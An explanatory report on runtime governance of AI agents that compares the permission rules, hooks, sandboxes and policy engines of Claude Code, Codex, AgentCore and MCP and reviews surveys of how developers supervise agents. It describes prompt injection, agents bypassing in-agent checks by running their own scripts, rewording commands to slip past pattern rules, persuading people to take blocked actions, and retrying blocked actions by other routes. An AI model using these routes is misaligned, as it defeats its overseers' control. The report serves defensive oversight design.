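# Runtime governance of AI agents: why developers rely on manual supervision and ad hoc guardrails, and what a standard mechanism would need

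## What an agent does while it runs, and where its actions can be checked

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses a sequence of actions and carries them out through tools, such as querying a database, running a command, or sending an email. Runtime governance means checking those actions while the agent is running, rather than testing the model beforehand or reviewing the logs afterwards. Companies now let agents work on live customer records and mail servers, but the industry has no common mechanism for this kind of checking. Developers instead write instructions to the model, build restrictions into each application separately, and have the software ask a person before certain actions.

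Researchers raised this concern before most of the products existed. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues proposed seven practices, including human approval for high-stakes actions and a second AI system to monitor the first. They also asked how to keep the approvals from becoming a "rubber stamp". Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warned in *Visibility into AI Agents* that an agent might take several consequential actions before anyone noticed, and proposed identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argued that agents would need shared systems and protocols outside the agents themselves, much as the internet needs HTTPS.

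### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, passes it information and executes the actions it requests. The two run in a loop:

1. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will read at this step: the developer's instructions, the user's task, a list of the available tools, and a record of what has happened so far.
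2. The model reads the context and writes a reply. The reply is either a final answer or a tool call, a request for one action with the details filled in (which database and which query, or which address and which message).
3. The harness executes the tool call, using whatever credentials the developer has given it.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and goes back to step 2.

The loop ends when the model writes a final answer, when the harness reaches a limit the developer set, or when somebody stops it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports runs ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. Many agents also have a long-term memory, so material from earlier sessions can enter the context. A tool call can also hand part of the task to another agent, which then runs its own loop.

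The model requests actions, but only the harness accesses the database or the mail server. The natural place to check an action is between steps 2 and 3, when it is still only a request and a person or a program can refuse it.

Step 4 matters just as much because it mixes material from very different sources. A revenue figure that the agent read at the start can turn up in an email forty steps later. Text from a web page enters the same context as the developer's instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell the two apart. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, planting text in material the agent will read and hoping to redirect its behaviour.

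Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a company that tells an agent to prepare a quarterly report. The agent might query the customer database for new accounts, pull revenue from the finance system, search the web for competitors' prices, draw some charts and email the finished document to a recipient outside the company. Nobody programmed that order, and on another run the same agent might start with the web search, query the finance system twice and skip the charts. A developer therefore can't read through the steps before running the agent, as they could with a conventional script.

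Taken one at a time, the actions are unremarkable. Reading revenue data is part of the job, and the company sends email to outsiders all day. The danger lies in the combination. If the report carries unpublished revenue to somebody who should not have it, the leak has come about through two permitted actions, and an inspector who looked at only the database query, or only the email, could easily miss it. (Kaptein and colleagues build a formal model on this point, in which rules apply to the execution path, the ordered record of the steps an agent has taken so far.)

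### Five controls in common use

Kaptein and colleagues sort the controls that organisations already use into five kinds: instructions in the prompt, access control, checks inside the agent, content filters and human approval. They conclude that all five are useful but none is sufficient. That conclusion deserves some suspicion, because the paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and two of its three authors work at Kyvvu, a company developing the sort of product the paper recommends. The quarterly report is a fair test of the conclusion.

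An instruction in the prompt can make an action less likely but cannot block it. A developer can write "never email customer data outside the company without approval" into the context in under a minute, but this doesn't change step 3 of the loop. If the model requests the email anyway, the harness sends it. The model might request it because it misinterprets or ignores the instruction, or because a page it found during the web search contains a planted instruction that contradicts it.

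Access control does stop actions. If the developer removes the email tool, or gives the harness a database account with no rights to the finance tables, nothing in the context can restore that access. But access control usually depends only on who is asking and what kind of action it is, not on what the agent did earlier. The report agent needs both the finance data and email, and with both it can leak the data. The developer could, for example, limit email to a list of approved recipients, which would stop mail to strangers but wouldn't stop the agent from sending the wrong figures to someone on the list.

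*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) makes a similar criticism of network rules: a rule that lets an agent reach the payments system does not limit which payments it may make. Shavit and colleagues pointed out that an agent could also get around a restriction without hacking, by sending a permitted email that persuades a person to take the action it cannot.

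A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. It works on the same principle as access control, but at a lower level, and Kaptein and colleagues do not count it as a separate kind of control. They treat it as a practical requirement for high-risk agents that can write and run their own code, because such agents may otherwise get around the other controls.

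That problem is worst for checks inside the agent. Developers call many things guardrails, including plain instructions, which cannot block anything. Kaptein and colleagues use the word for checks that are part of the agent's own program, such as an output filter, a classifier, or a step in which the model critiques its own draft. A self-critique step is another call to a language model and can fail in the same ways as an instruction. A hard-coded test that rejects mail to unknown domains does block that mail, but an agent that can run code could write a short script that sends email directly, bypassing the test.

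Putting the check inside the agent is a problem even when the agent cannot do this. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that the team under pressure to ship the agent also maintains the check and can change it in the same release. They call such checks the most common approach in practice and structurally the weakest. Both work at a vendor, Aurite AI, and they give no count, so "most common" is an impression. Their structural argument does not depend on how common the checks are. A check inside the agent can stop ordinary mistakes, but it is not a reliable safeguard against an agent that runs code.

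Content filters sit outside the agent and scan the material in a single step for things like personal data, hate speech or misinformation. A filter on outgoing mail would catch a customer's social security number in a report and could hold the message back. It would probably pass a sentence saying that revenue fell four per cent, because nothing in the sentence marks the figure as unpublished. The figure is confidential because it came from the finance system thirty steps earlier, and a content filter can't stop a message because of where its contents came from.

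With human approval the harness pauses between steps 2 and 3 and displays a permission prompt, a request that a person approve or refuse one proposed tool call. If the person refuses, nothing happens. Approval can therefore stop any action that triggers a prompt, and the reviewer may have knowledge that no rule contains, for instance that the recipient changed employers last week. Kaptein and colleagues raise three objections all the same:

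- A company with many agents will generate more requests than its staff can meaningfully review.
- The damage may precede the request. The report agent could have typed a customer's name into a web search long before it asked about the email.
- An attacker may lead an agent to the approval point through a series of steps that each look harmless, so that the final request looks harmless too.

All of this depends on a reviewer who reads and understands the prompt. Shavit and colleagues doubted that in 2023, because users need enough context to understand what they are approving, and those who must approve many actions have to approve each one quickly. Usage records now show how often people approve. Some agents run unattended, with no person available to approve or stop actions as they happen. In that case, the harness can only wait, refuse by default or go ahead by default.

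The conclusion of Kaptein and colleagues mostly holds for this example. Four of the five controls, in their usual form, cannot connect the email to the earlier query. A human reviewer could, if the prompt displayed the earlier steps and the reviewer took the time to look at them. Kaptein and colleagues want a policy engine to make the connection instead. This is software outside the agent that decides on each proposed action by applying written rules and taking the earlier steps into account. The engine could still require human approval as one of its responses.

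### What counts as a runtime mechanism

A runtime mechanism is any check that operates while the agent runs, before an action takes effect, and that can allow the action, refuse it, change it or escalate it to somebody else. Oswal and Cadeddu call a decision that comes after the effect "not a control but a report". An instruction in the prompt does not qualify as a runtime mechanism because it cannot refuse an action. Policy engines, access control, filters on outgoing mail and permission prompts all qualify, whatever their other weaknesses.

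Logs, however detailed, also can't stop an action before it takes effect, yet they may be all a company has. Kaptein and colleagues describe a company that rents an agent as a service from another firm, which supplies a record of what the agent did but gives the customer no point at which to step in. The customer can find the leaked report in the log and raise the alarm, but only after the report has gone out.

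A developer who controls the environment can put the check around each tool, in the harness, or on the connection between the harness and the model. With a check around the email tool, for example, the tool applies the rules before sending. Kaptein and colleagues regard the choice as an engineering detail so long as no action executes without passing through the check. They separate voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the check and could skip it, from enforced compliance, where the agent can reach the tool only through the check, and they hold that only enforced compliance supports a guarantee. Even with enforced compliance, generated code can take actions that are not checked individually. If the report agent writes a script and asks the harness to run it, the check may register one tool call while the script reads three databases and opens a network connection.

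### Three meanings of "standard"

A "standard mechanism" for such checks could mean at least three different things.

A standard mechanism could mean a shared format for rules. A company would write "no external email after a read of the finance tables, unless a named person approves" once, and every agent product it used would interpret the rule the same way. It could also mean a shared point of enforcement. Every product would let outside software inspect and refuse a tool call at the same point in the agent's loop, just before the call runs, and each company could write its rules in any format. Or it could mean a shared level of assurance, with an agreed way to show how well a check works. This might be a maximum false negative rate (the share of dangerous actions that the check lets through) on an agreed set of tests.

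Any of these can easily exist without the others. Two companies could use the same rule format while one of them applied the rules only to the previous day's logs, after its agents had already acted. A common point of enforcement does little good if the rules are bad. A vendor could pass a demanding test with a design that nobody else can connect to.

None of the three seems to have been in general use by the summer of 2026, judging by *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The consensus found the strongest convergence in attribution, where developers increasingly give agents their own identity credentials. By contrast, tooling for runtime monitoring and oversight "primarily lives inside individual systems". Standards are emerging for telemetry, the data that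 an agent emits about its own activity, but a common format only makes it easier to read what an agent did and does not by itself prevent anything. The companion report to the consensus adds that the leading laboratories and platforms have independently built rather similar controls.

This is not obviously a problem. Chan and colleagues noted in their 2025 infrastructure paper that oversight layers, which let a person or another actor intervene in an agent's actions, help at once even if hardly anybody else has them, whereas some other kinds of infrastructure are useless without wide adoption (an agent's ID helps only if other parties recognise it). A company that wants to stop its report agent from leaking revenue figures can therefore add a check without waiting for the rest of the industry. Because checks are useful without wide adoption, their usefulness alone does not justify a standard.

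This leaves three questions to answer from the evidence. The first is why developers work as they do. They may lack better tools, they may find prompts and instructions good enough for work that they supervise anyway, or stricter checks may take too much time. The second is whether the practice still works in unattended deployments, which remove the only one of the five controls that can draw on a person's judgement. The third is what a standard would give a company that it could not get by carefully building its own check.

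## What agent products and protocols provide

Vendors already ship runtime governance mechanisms, some of them elaborate. The best documented are in coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer and can do damage there within seconds. Both can also connect to outside tools such as a mail server or a company database. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a platform where companies run their own agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect an agent to its tools.

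The agent that prepares the quarterly report could use any of these, so this section compares them using one rule. The agent must not send email outside the company after reading restricted records. To apply this rule, a check must determine, when the agent requests an email, whether the address is outside the company and whether the agent read anything restricted earlier in the task.

### How developers write rules

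In Claude Code, a permission rule is the name of a tool, optionally followed by a pattern in brackets. For example, `Bash(git push *)` covers shell commands that begin with "git push". Developers can write allow rules, which let matching calls run without a permission prompt, ask rules, which force a prompt, and deny rules, which refuse the call. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. A developer who denies all `aws` commands therefore can't exempt a harmless one with a narrower allow rule.

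The harness applies these rules itself, so an instruction in the prompt cannot change them. But they match the text of a command, and the same command can be written in many ways. A rule against `git push` misses `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and points developers to the sandbox for limits that must hold.

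Claude Code accepts mods, which are plugins that run inside its own process. A mod can also approve a call that a deny rule blocks, unless the computer has centrally managed settings or the user has signed in on a Team or Enterprise plan.

Developers can write hooks for anything that a pattern cannot express. Hooks are scripts that the harness runs at fixed points in the agent loop. The worked example in Anthropic's *Hooks reference* blocks recursive deletions. When the agent requests a shell command that starts with `rm`, the harness passes the full command to the script before running it. If the script finds `rm -rf`, it returns "deny" with a reason, and the harness drops the call and shows the model the reason. If the script returns nothing, the call must still pass the ordinary rules.

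Codex relies more on its sandbox. In the default set-up described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can read files, edit them and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it has no network access. The operating system enforces these limits, and the agent must ask for approval to write elsewhere or use the network. Developers can add rules that allow commands with a given prefix, prompt for approval or forbid them. When several rules match, Codex applies the strictest. Codex also has hooks.

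AgentCore has a policy engine whose rules companies write in Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon developed for access control. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides one that permits it. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, say this provides strong guarantees for individual requests. They describe Microsoft's and Google's platforms similarly, as controlling permissions, tool access, logging and policy enforcement.

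### Defaults

Anthropic changed Claude Code's default permission mode twice in 2026. Earlier in the year, a person had to approve every file write and shell command unless the user changed the settings, according to Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Auto mode passes that decision to a model reviewer, a second AI model that judges proposed actions. By September, it was the starting mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still started with permission prompts, according to *Choose a permission mode*. By late November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Permission modes*. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with prompts.

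In June 2026, OpenAI's Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default. It made fewer requests because most of its work stayed inside the sandbox. A developer could change one setting to send eligible requests to a reviewer agent instead.

Codex's default prevents a script from uploading a file, even if the upload looks harmless, because the script has no network access, whereas Claude Code's default stops the upload only if a model identifies it as dangerous. Claude Code also has a sandbox for shell commands, but Anthropic lists it as an optional extra layer for auto mode.

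### When nobody is there to approve

When a developer starts Claude Code from a script, it defaults instead to the mode that asks for approval. Since nobody can answer, the harness refuses every call that needs approval. The developer can approve calls in advance with allow rules or a hook, or supply another program to answer the requests. For automated build pipelines, Anthropic also offers a `dontAsk` mode, which refuses anything that would otherwise cause a prompt.

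A refusal does not end the run. In an interactive session, auto mode goes back to asking the user after the model reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total. A scripted run usually has no user to ask, so the action stays blocked and the agent carries on. It may find a harmless way to finish the task, or it may try another way to get the same result, which the rules would then have to block as well.

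Developers can turn off most of the checks. For fully unattended runs, Anthropic suggested in September 2026 skipping permission prompts and running the agent in a container or virtual machine. Deny rules still apply in that mode. The container protects the computer, but the report agent inside it could still email the finance data.

Codex users can turn off approval prompts while keeping the sandbox, and the agent then does what it can within those limits. For automated pipelines, OpenAI lists a combination of settings that lets the agent only read files. If a developer has chosen the reviewer agent, an action does not run if its review fails or times out. The reviewer agent handles only requests that would otherwise go to a person, so actions inside the sandbox get no extra review. AgentCore applies its rules without relying on a person, so it makes the same decisions in unattended and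 supervised runs.

A record of the agent's actions matters more when nobody watched the run. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the user's computer, and by default the model reviewer blocks the agent from writing to it. Codex can export a log entry for each approval decision, including whether a user or a setting made it. OpenAI leaves this export off by default, so a team that looks for the log only after discovering a leak may find that it was never exported. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that enterprise and education customers can also get activity logs through a separate compliance service.

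### What MCP leaves to the application

In the running example, the database query and the email could both travel over MCP. The protocol does not contain a common check, although it looks like an obvious place for one because so many tool calls pass through it. The 2025 versions of the specification recommend a "human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations", but they use the word SHOULD, which in technical standards means that an implementer may depart from the recommendation for good reason. An application that never shows a permission prompt can therefore still conform to the protocol. Its developer decides whether to ask for permission, whom to ask, what to display, and what happens if nobody answers.

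*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes the same division of labour. MCP standardises how an application connects to tools and data, while the surrounding system has to settle who authorises an action, what limits it and how to record the decision. Jin, Jiao and Tong have a reason to emphasise this gap, because they are presenting their own software to fill it, but the protocol's wording supports them.

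Tools can carry labels that influence approval, and products handle these labels differently. Codex always requires approval for a tool labeled as destructive. Claude Code uses Anthropic's own label, `anthropic/requiresUserInteraction`, for tools that need a person's answer. In both cases, the tool's author has to attach the label. OpenAI says connected apps prompt for approval when a tool is labeled as having side effects, so a mail tool with no labels might not trigger a prompt.

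The table compares the four as their makers describe them. Claude Code's entries date from November 2026 and Codex's mostly from June.

| | Claude Code | Codex | AgentCore | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check runs | In the harness, with an optional sandbox for shell commands | In the harness and in a sandbox that the operating system enforces | On the platform, outside the agent | In the application, if anywhere |
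| How a developer writes a rule | Tool name and pattern, or a script | Start of a command, list of network domains, or a script | Cedar policy | No rule format |
| Default | Model reviewer in interactive sessions | Free within the project folder, no network, prompt at the boundary | Refuse unless a rule permits | Application decides |
| No person present | Refuses calls that need approval, unless approved in advance | With prompts off, works within the sandbox | Same rules apply | Application decides |
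| Record | Session transcript on the user's computer | Event log, off by default | Platform logs | Application decides |
| Can the rule move elsewhere? | Patterns no, scripts with changes | Command rules no, scripts with changes | Only to another system that reads Cedar, with new names for tools and data | No rule to move |

### The email rule in each product

Claude Code's ordinary rules cannot express the email rule. Suppose the company connects its mail server through MCP. A settings file can deny the send tool or require approval each time, but Claude Code skips any settings-file rule that depends on the arguments of an MCP call. A deny rule on the command line can match the recipient if the tool takes the address as a single value, not a list, but the documented syntax has only a wildcard and no way to write "any address except ours". No rule can refer to an earlier call either, so the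 "after" condition cannot be expressed. The nearest substitute is to require approval for every email. In an unattended run, this blocks all email, including the report the agent was supposed to deliver.

The user could instead state the rule in conversation and rely on auto mode to apply it. Anthropic says the model reviewer treats such statements as grounds for blocking an action. But when Claude Code itself sends the request for review, it leaves out file reads and tool results, partly so that planted text can't manipulate the reviewer. If the restricted records were in a file, the reviewer would receive the email but not the read that made it forbidden. A developer can restore some of this information by writing a hook that attaches a note to a tool result. The harness also shortens long conversations, which can remove the user's instruction. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends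 a deny rule, but a deny rule cannot contain the condition.

A hook can do it. The harness tells the script where to find the session transcript, a detail that Anthropic had documented by October 2025, so the script can look back at earlier steps:

1. The developer attaches a hook to the mail tool.
2. The agent requests an email, and the harness passes the script the message and the location of the transcript.
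3. The script compares the recipient's domain with the company's and searches the transcript for queries that name a restricted table.
4. If the address is external and the script finds such a query, it returns "deny", and the harness does not send the email.

This hook is a runtime mechanism, and an administrator can install it for a whole organisation so that users can't remove it. But the company has to write it, test it and keep its list of restricted tables up to date. The search can miss a table read by a script the agent runs, because the transcript may not name the table. Hooks also run when a subagent makes the call, but the developer would have to check that the search covers records the parent agent read.

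Codex's default sandbox already stops the agent from emailing the figures with a script of its own. The sandbox's network rules cover only commands and the programs they start, so they don't apply to a connected mail app. A hook might block that route. *Codex CLI Hooks* (Vaughan, 2026), a third-party guide from April, lists the transcript's location among the things a Codex hook receives. But it reports that such hooks then ran only before shell commands, so they could not stop an email sent through an app. Hooks probably cover more now, since a developer's project, *Codex CLI Adapter*, also lists file edits.

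The other option in Codex is to write the rule in plain language for the reviewer agent. Its standard policy already covers sending private data to untrusted destinations, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a company can customise that policy. The reviewer reads a compact transcript, so it may be able to connect the email to the earlier read. However, it reviews only the requests that reach it, and the model has to judge each time whether the two are connected.

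On AgentCore, the external half of the rule is easy and the "after" is the problem. Marín and Chaudhary describe its Cedar engine as evaluating each action with no memory of what came before. They're promoting a framework of their own that tracks behaviour over time, and have not yet tested it empirically, but they present it as a complement to AgentCore and not a replacement. Cedar itself can test any fact that arrives with a request. If the application kept track of what the agent had read, the rule might look roughly like this:

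```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when { context.recipient_is_external && context.has_read_restricted };
```

The rule is short and easy to audit, but the hard part is setting `has_read_restricted` correctly. Other software has to detect the read, record it and attach that record to the email request, and the company would need a way to get this information into AgentCore's requests. If that software misses a read, Cedar will permit the email.

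MCP provides no way to express the rule. The query and the email are separate calls, which may go to separate servers, and only the application making the calls has access to both.

### Moving a rule to another product

Agent products are starting to resemble one another in how they handle hooks, the scripts that run just before a tool call. According to *Codex CLI Adapter*, Codex hooks return their decision in the same format as Claude Code's. The coding agent from Snowflake, a data company, uses the same field names for the decision, its reason and any change to the call. GitHub Copilot's software development kit also lets a developer's code approve or block a tool call before it runs.

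Despite the resemblance, the scripts aren't interchangeable. A developer moving the email hook from Claude Code to Codex would have to register it in a different configuration file, and the user would have to review and trust it, as OpenAI requires for new hooks. Some tools have different names, and the script would have to read Codex's transcript instead of Claude Code's. Vibe, the coding agent from the French company Mistral AI, supports its own hooks, but Mistral AI states that hooks in plugins written for Claude Code do not run in it. The existence of an adapter project suggests that developers want to reuse their hooks but can't do so directly.

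Claude Code, Codex and AgentCore can each refuse an action before it takes effect, and a determined company could enforce something close to the email rule on at least one of them. This weakens the claim that agents have no mechanism for runtime checks. The documentation supports the narrower claim that several mechanisms exist but a rule written for one will not run unchanged on another. Of the three possible meanings of "standard", a shared point of enforcement is the closest to existing, since vendors are copying one another's hooks without formal agreement. A shared format for rules is much further away. Cedar is the best candidate among these products because other software can use it, but a Cedar rule still refers to the tools and data of one system. The documentation mentions no agreed test of how well the checks work.

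### What documentation can and cannot establish

Vendors' documents describe the controls customers can switch on, but not how many customers have done so. They mostly describe how the controls are meant to work, without testing whether they do. Anthropic calls some of its file rules a "best-effort attempt".

The documents also go out of date quickly. In September 2026, Claude Code started Enterprise customers with permission prompts, but by late November it no longer did. Between 26 May and 7 June of the same year, OpenAI changed how Codex users save their preferred combinations of settings. A company that wrote its controls around either product would have to reread the documentation every few weeks or stay on one version.

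Products with long public manuals are probably not typical. The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded the design, capabilities and safety features of 30 agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found that most developers disclosed little about safety or evaluations. Developers may have safeguards they don't publish, but a customer who can't find out what happens when nobody answers a permission prompt has to test the product or ask the vendor. The public manuals for Claude Code and Codex do explain this, so a comparison based on those two products may make the industry look better prepared than it is.

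## What developers and organisations say they do, and why

Most of the evidence on which of these controls people use comes from asking them. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses about agents already in production or in a pilot. The interviewed teams' agents processed insurance claims, handled HR requests, diagnosed outages and migrated code, so the study covers much more than coding assistants. Most of the researchers work at universities, and a few work at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Companies including Google, Amazon and SAP supported the research with gifts.

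### How far agents run before a person steps in

The survey asked "how many steps or cycles can execute autonomously until user input is required". Of the 60 people who answered for a deployed agent, 68% chose ten or fewer and 47% chose four or fewer. Prototypes and research agents tended to run longer. If the quarterly report took forty steps, most of these deployed agents would have stopped for user input at least three times.

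However, the question doesn't separate approval from other kinds of input. A support agent that answers a customer and waits for a reply is also waiting for user input, even though nobody has checked its answer. The 68% figure therefore shows that most deployed agents worked in short stretches in 2025, but not that people approved their actions.

Pan and colleagues also report that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but this figure calls for even more caution because the question didn't ask respondents to pick a primary method. The 31 respondents ticked every method that gave them confidence in the quality of their agent's output. Twenty-three ticked a human method, such as expert review, sixteen ticked a method in which a model judges the output, and thirteen ticked rule-based checks. Checking the quality of an output is also different from approving a tool call.

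At one company described in the interviews, the agent recommends an action on live systems and an engineer carries it out. Two other teams have a second model score its confidence in each response, then send experts the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

Most teams had also set limits, before any human review, on what could go wrong. Sixteen of the 20 gave their agents a fixed sequence of tasks. Six let agents read but not change anything, and three kept them in a sandbox. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it, and reported that agents could still get around those limits when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

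Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own networks and events for agent builders, and warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. They are now working on direct audits of deployed systems, which should show whether teams work the way they say they do.

### What developers do with permission prompts

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners about individual permission prompts. The five university researchers interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 went on to the questions about permissions. They recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, and did not pay participants.

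Around half of respondents (48%) said they read permission requests carefully, while a third said they skim them and a fifth said they approve by default. Most (77%) check more closely when a request would let the agent write, delete or gain higher privileges. Once the agent is working, 69% interrupt or redirect it when they need to, 52% check the result at the end, and 40% let it run with little active monitoring. Half set limits in advance. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so these groups overlap.

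Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. In another question, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, many more than said they read the requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. They also cite an eye-tracking study of code review that found a gap between what reviewers said they would do with AI-generated code and what they did. Usage records are a better guide than surveys to how many harmful actions people approve without noticing, because surveys only record habits as people remember them.

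For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent work and mostly reviewed the finished code. How closely they reviewed it depended on the job. One read and approved every line that went into a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

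### What security staff report

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026 about their organisations' AI agents. In the results, published as *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 53% said their agents handle low-risk tasks alone while people review riskier actions, 24% said a person is involved in most tasks, and 13% reported full autonomy. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% require human approval, 24% require a log entry, and only 11% block the action automatically.

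The finding that drew the most attention was that 65% of respondents reported at least one agent-related incident in the past year. The press release doesn't define an incident, so the term could cover anything from a brief outage to a serious data breach. It also says that 61% reported data exposure, 43% disruption and 35% financial loss. According to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, these are shares of the organisations that had incidents, which would mean that about 40% of all respondents reported data exposure and 23% a financial loss. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* repeated the 65% figure without mentioning the sample or the sponsor, and its wording suggests that the incidents caused all three kinds of harm.

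Token Security, which sells tools for controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, although the alliance analysed the answers itself. Such a company gains customers when security managers believe that agents are out of control, and a broad definition of "incident" would be enough to produce a high number without any falsification. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), appeared five days earlier, sponsored by a different security vendor, Zenity, and reported a noticeably lower incident rate.

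The 65% could also be too low, because respondents can't report incidents involving agents they haven't found. Although 68% were highly confident that they could see their organisation's agents, 82% had discovered agents in the past year that they hadn't known about. The answers about human review also describe only the agents that the security team knows about.

### A home-made check at Nuro

Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, is a good example of an ad hoc guardrail. The account comes from Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a customer story that Anthropic published to promote auto mode, the model reviewer in Claude Code. Before auto mode existed, a Nuro engineer named Kai Zhou started building his own version with a hook:

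1. When the agent requested an action, the hook sent it to a small AI model.
2. If the action was routine, the model approved it and the agent carried on. This happened about 90% of the time.
3. If the action was sensitive, the hook sent it to Slack, the company's chat service, for a person to review.

Nuro's engineers hated sitting through approval prompts, but the company couldn't let them skip the prompts because the security and legal risks were too high. Zhou's hook was a compromise. In a session with 200 requests, it would have sent about 20 to a person.

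The 90% is the share of actions that the model approved, and it doesn't measure how many of those approvals were right. Vorwerck doesn't report how many dangerous actions the model approved or how many harmless ones it sent to Slack. Zhou shelved the hook, which was still a prototype, after Anthropic released auto mode.

Zhou now runs three or four sessions at once, and one of them worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., much longer than an agent that stops after ten steps would run. Nuro's engineers still block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletions, in their settings, and Zhou returns to manual review when the agent comments on a colleague's code. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company in the same story, an engineering manager set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages on its own.

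Anthropic had a strong incentive to choose satisfied customers. The story is decent evidence that a developer built such a check and why he wanted it, but it can't show how common these checks are or how well this one worked.

### Why people still supervise by hand

The best-supported reason is that agents make mistakes. Pan and colleagues asked people to rank five groups of challenges. Of the 29 who ranked them for a deployed agent, 11 put core technical performance first and only one put transparency and governance first. Core technical performance includes scalability and speed as well as reliability. In the interviews, teams said they relied on expert review because their tests were incomplete and errors became more common as tasks grew more complex.

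*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (January 2026) tested leading models on realistic tasks and likewise concluded that they were not yet reliable enough to work independently for long periods. Its description of how companies supervise agents comes from Pan and colleagues, so it isn't separate evidence about practice. The overnight sessions at Nuro suggest that this reason already matters less for some coding work, at least where the agent can measure its own progress.

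There is also good evidence that rules are hard to write in advance. Code is unusually easy to check because a program can compile it and run tests. One of the interviewed teams built an agent for insurance claims, where a mistake may only become apparent through a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient's treatment. Pan and colleagues think rule-based checks were less popular than human review because work like customer support and HR requires judgement that simple rules can't capture.

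Developers have similar trouble with coding agents. At Garner Health, engineers maintained lists of approved commands by hand and still saw the harness reject commands that they had chained together. One of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. The access rule worked as written but didn't express what the person wanted. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often could not tell beforehand how much detail an agent would need in its instructions. Some people may prefer not to settle the rules beforehand. In an earlier study that Salerno and colleagues cite, participants could set standing rules in advance, but they set most of them to "ask", which left the decisions until the agent was running.

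There is weaker evidence that developers supervise agents by hand because frameworks are incompatible. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 had built their own agent software without a ready-made framework. They wanted it to fit their internal systems, they found the basic agent loop easy to write, and some had security policies that banned outside libraries. None of these reasons involves a check that failed to work across frameworks. Fragmentation may not be why people supervise by hand today, but it is an obstacle to a standard, because checks are harder to share when each team's harness is different.

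Unclear responsibility is the explanation with the least support. Bengio and colleagues propose that an agent's developer should build the means of oversight, and the company deploying it should decide how much oversight each kind of action needs. When agents pass work between organisations, whoever coordinates them should keep the oversight consistent. The proposal is some evidence that the industry has not fully settled these roles, but not that confusion over them leads companies to rely on human reviewers. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues had no say in the choice of model because another team had set up the agent. But an engineer at Gusto, the third company in Anthropic's story, had no doubt about his role. He still checks every tool call by hand when he works on production systems, because "you're still responsible for what happens".

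People probably supervise agents by hand partly because they lack better tools. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% wanted lasting records or audit logs and 56% wanted finer control over permissions or resources. Many of these respondents evidently supervise by hand with tools they want improved. One asked for agents that could use only selected folders and tools, so that nobody would have to watch them constantly.

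### When manual supervision is good enough

Finally, developers may rely on manual supervision because it takes little effort on a small scale. None of these studies measured that effort, but the working conditions they describe make this plausible. Two-thirds of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey could take minutes or longer to respond, so a short wait for a person matters little. About half served the company's own employees, who can often catch a mistake before it reaches a customer. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers they studied could skip live monitoring because they had already split the work into pieces small enough to check quickly.

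The quarterly report suits this approach. The agent prepares it four times a year, and a finance analyst could read each one before it leaves the company. The analyst would immediately recognise an unpublished revenue figure, and building and maintaining a hook to catch it could easily take longer than reading four reports. The company would still need to restrict the agent's access, since the analyst would see only the finished report, but careful reading is a reasonable control for a job this small. Pan and colleagues suggest that human review may remain a deliberate part of agent design even as models improve.

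Manual supervision stops working when there is too much to read or too little time to read it. One person told Salerno and colleagues that approval prompts defeat the purpose of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that, with three hours to deliver some work, they tested the code before shipping but read none of it. Such a deadline can undermine review even when the task is short.

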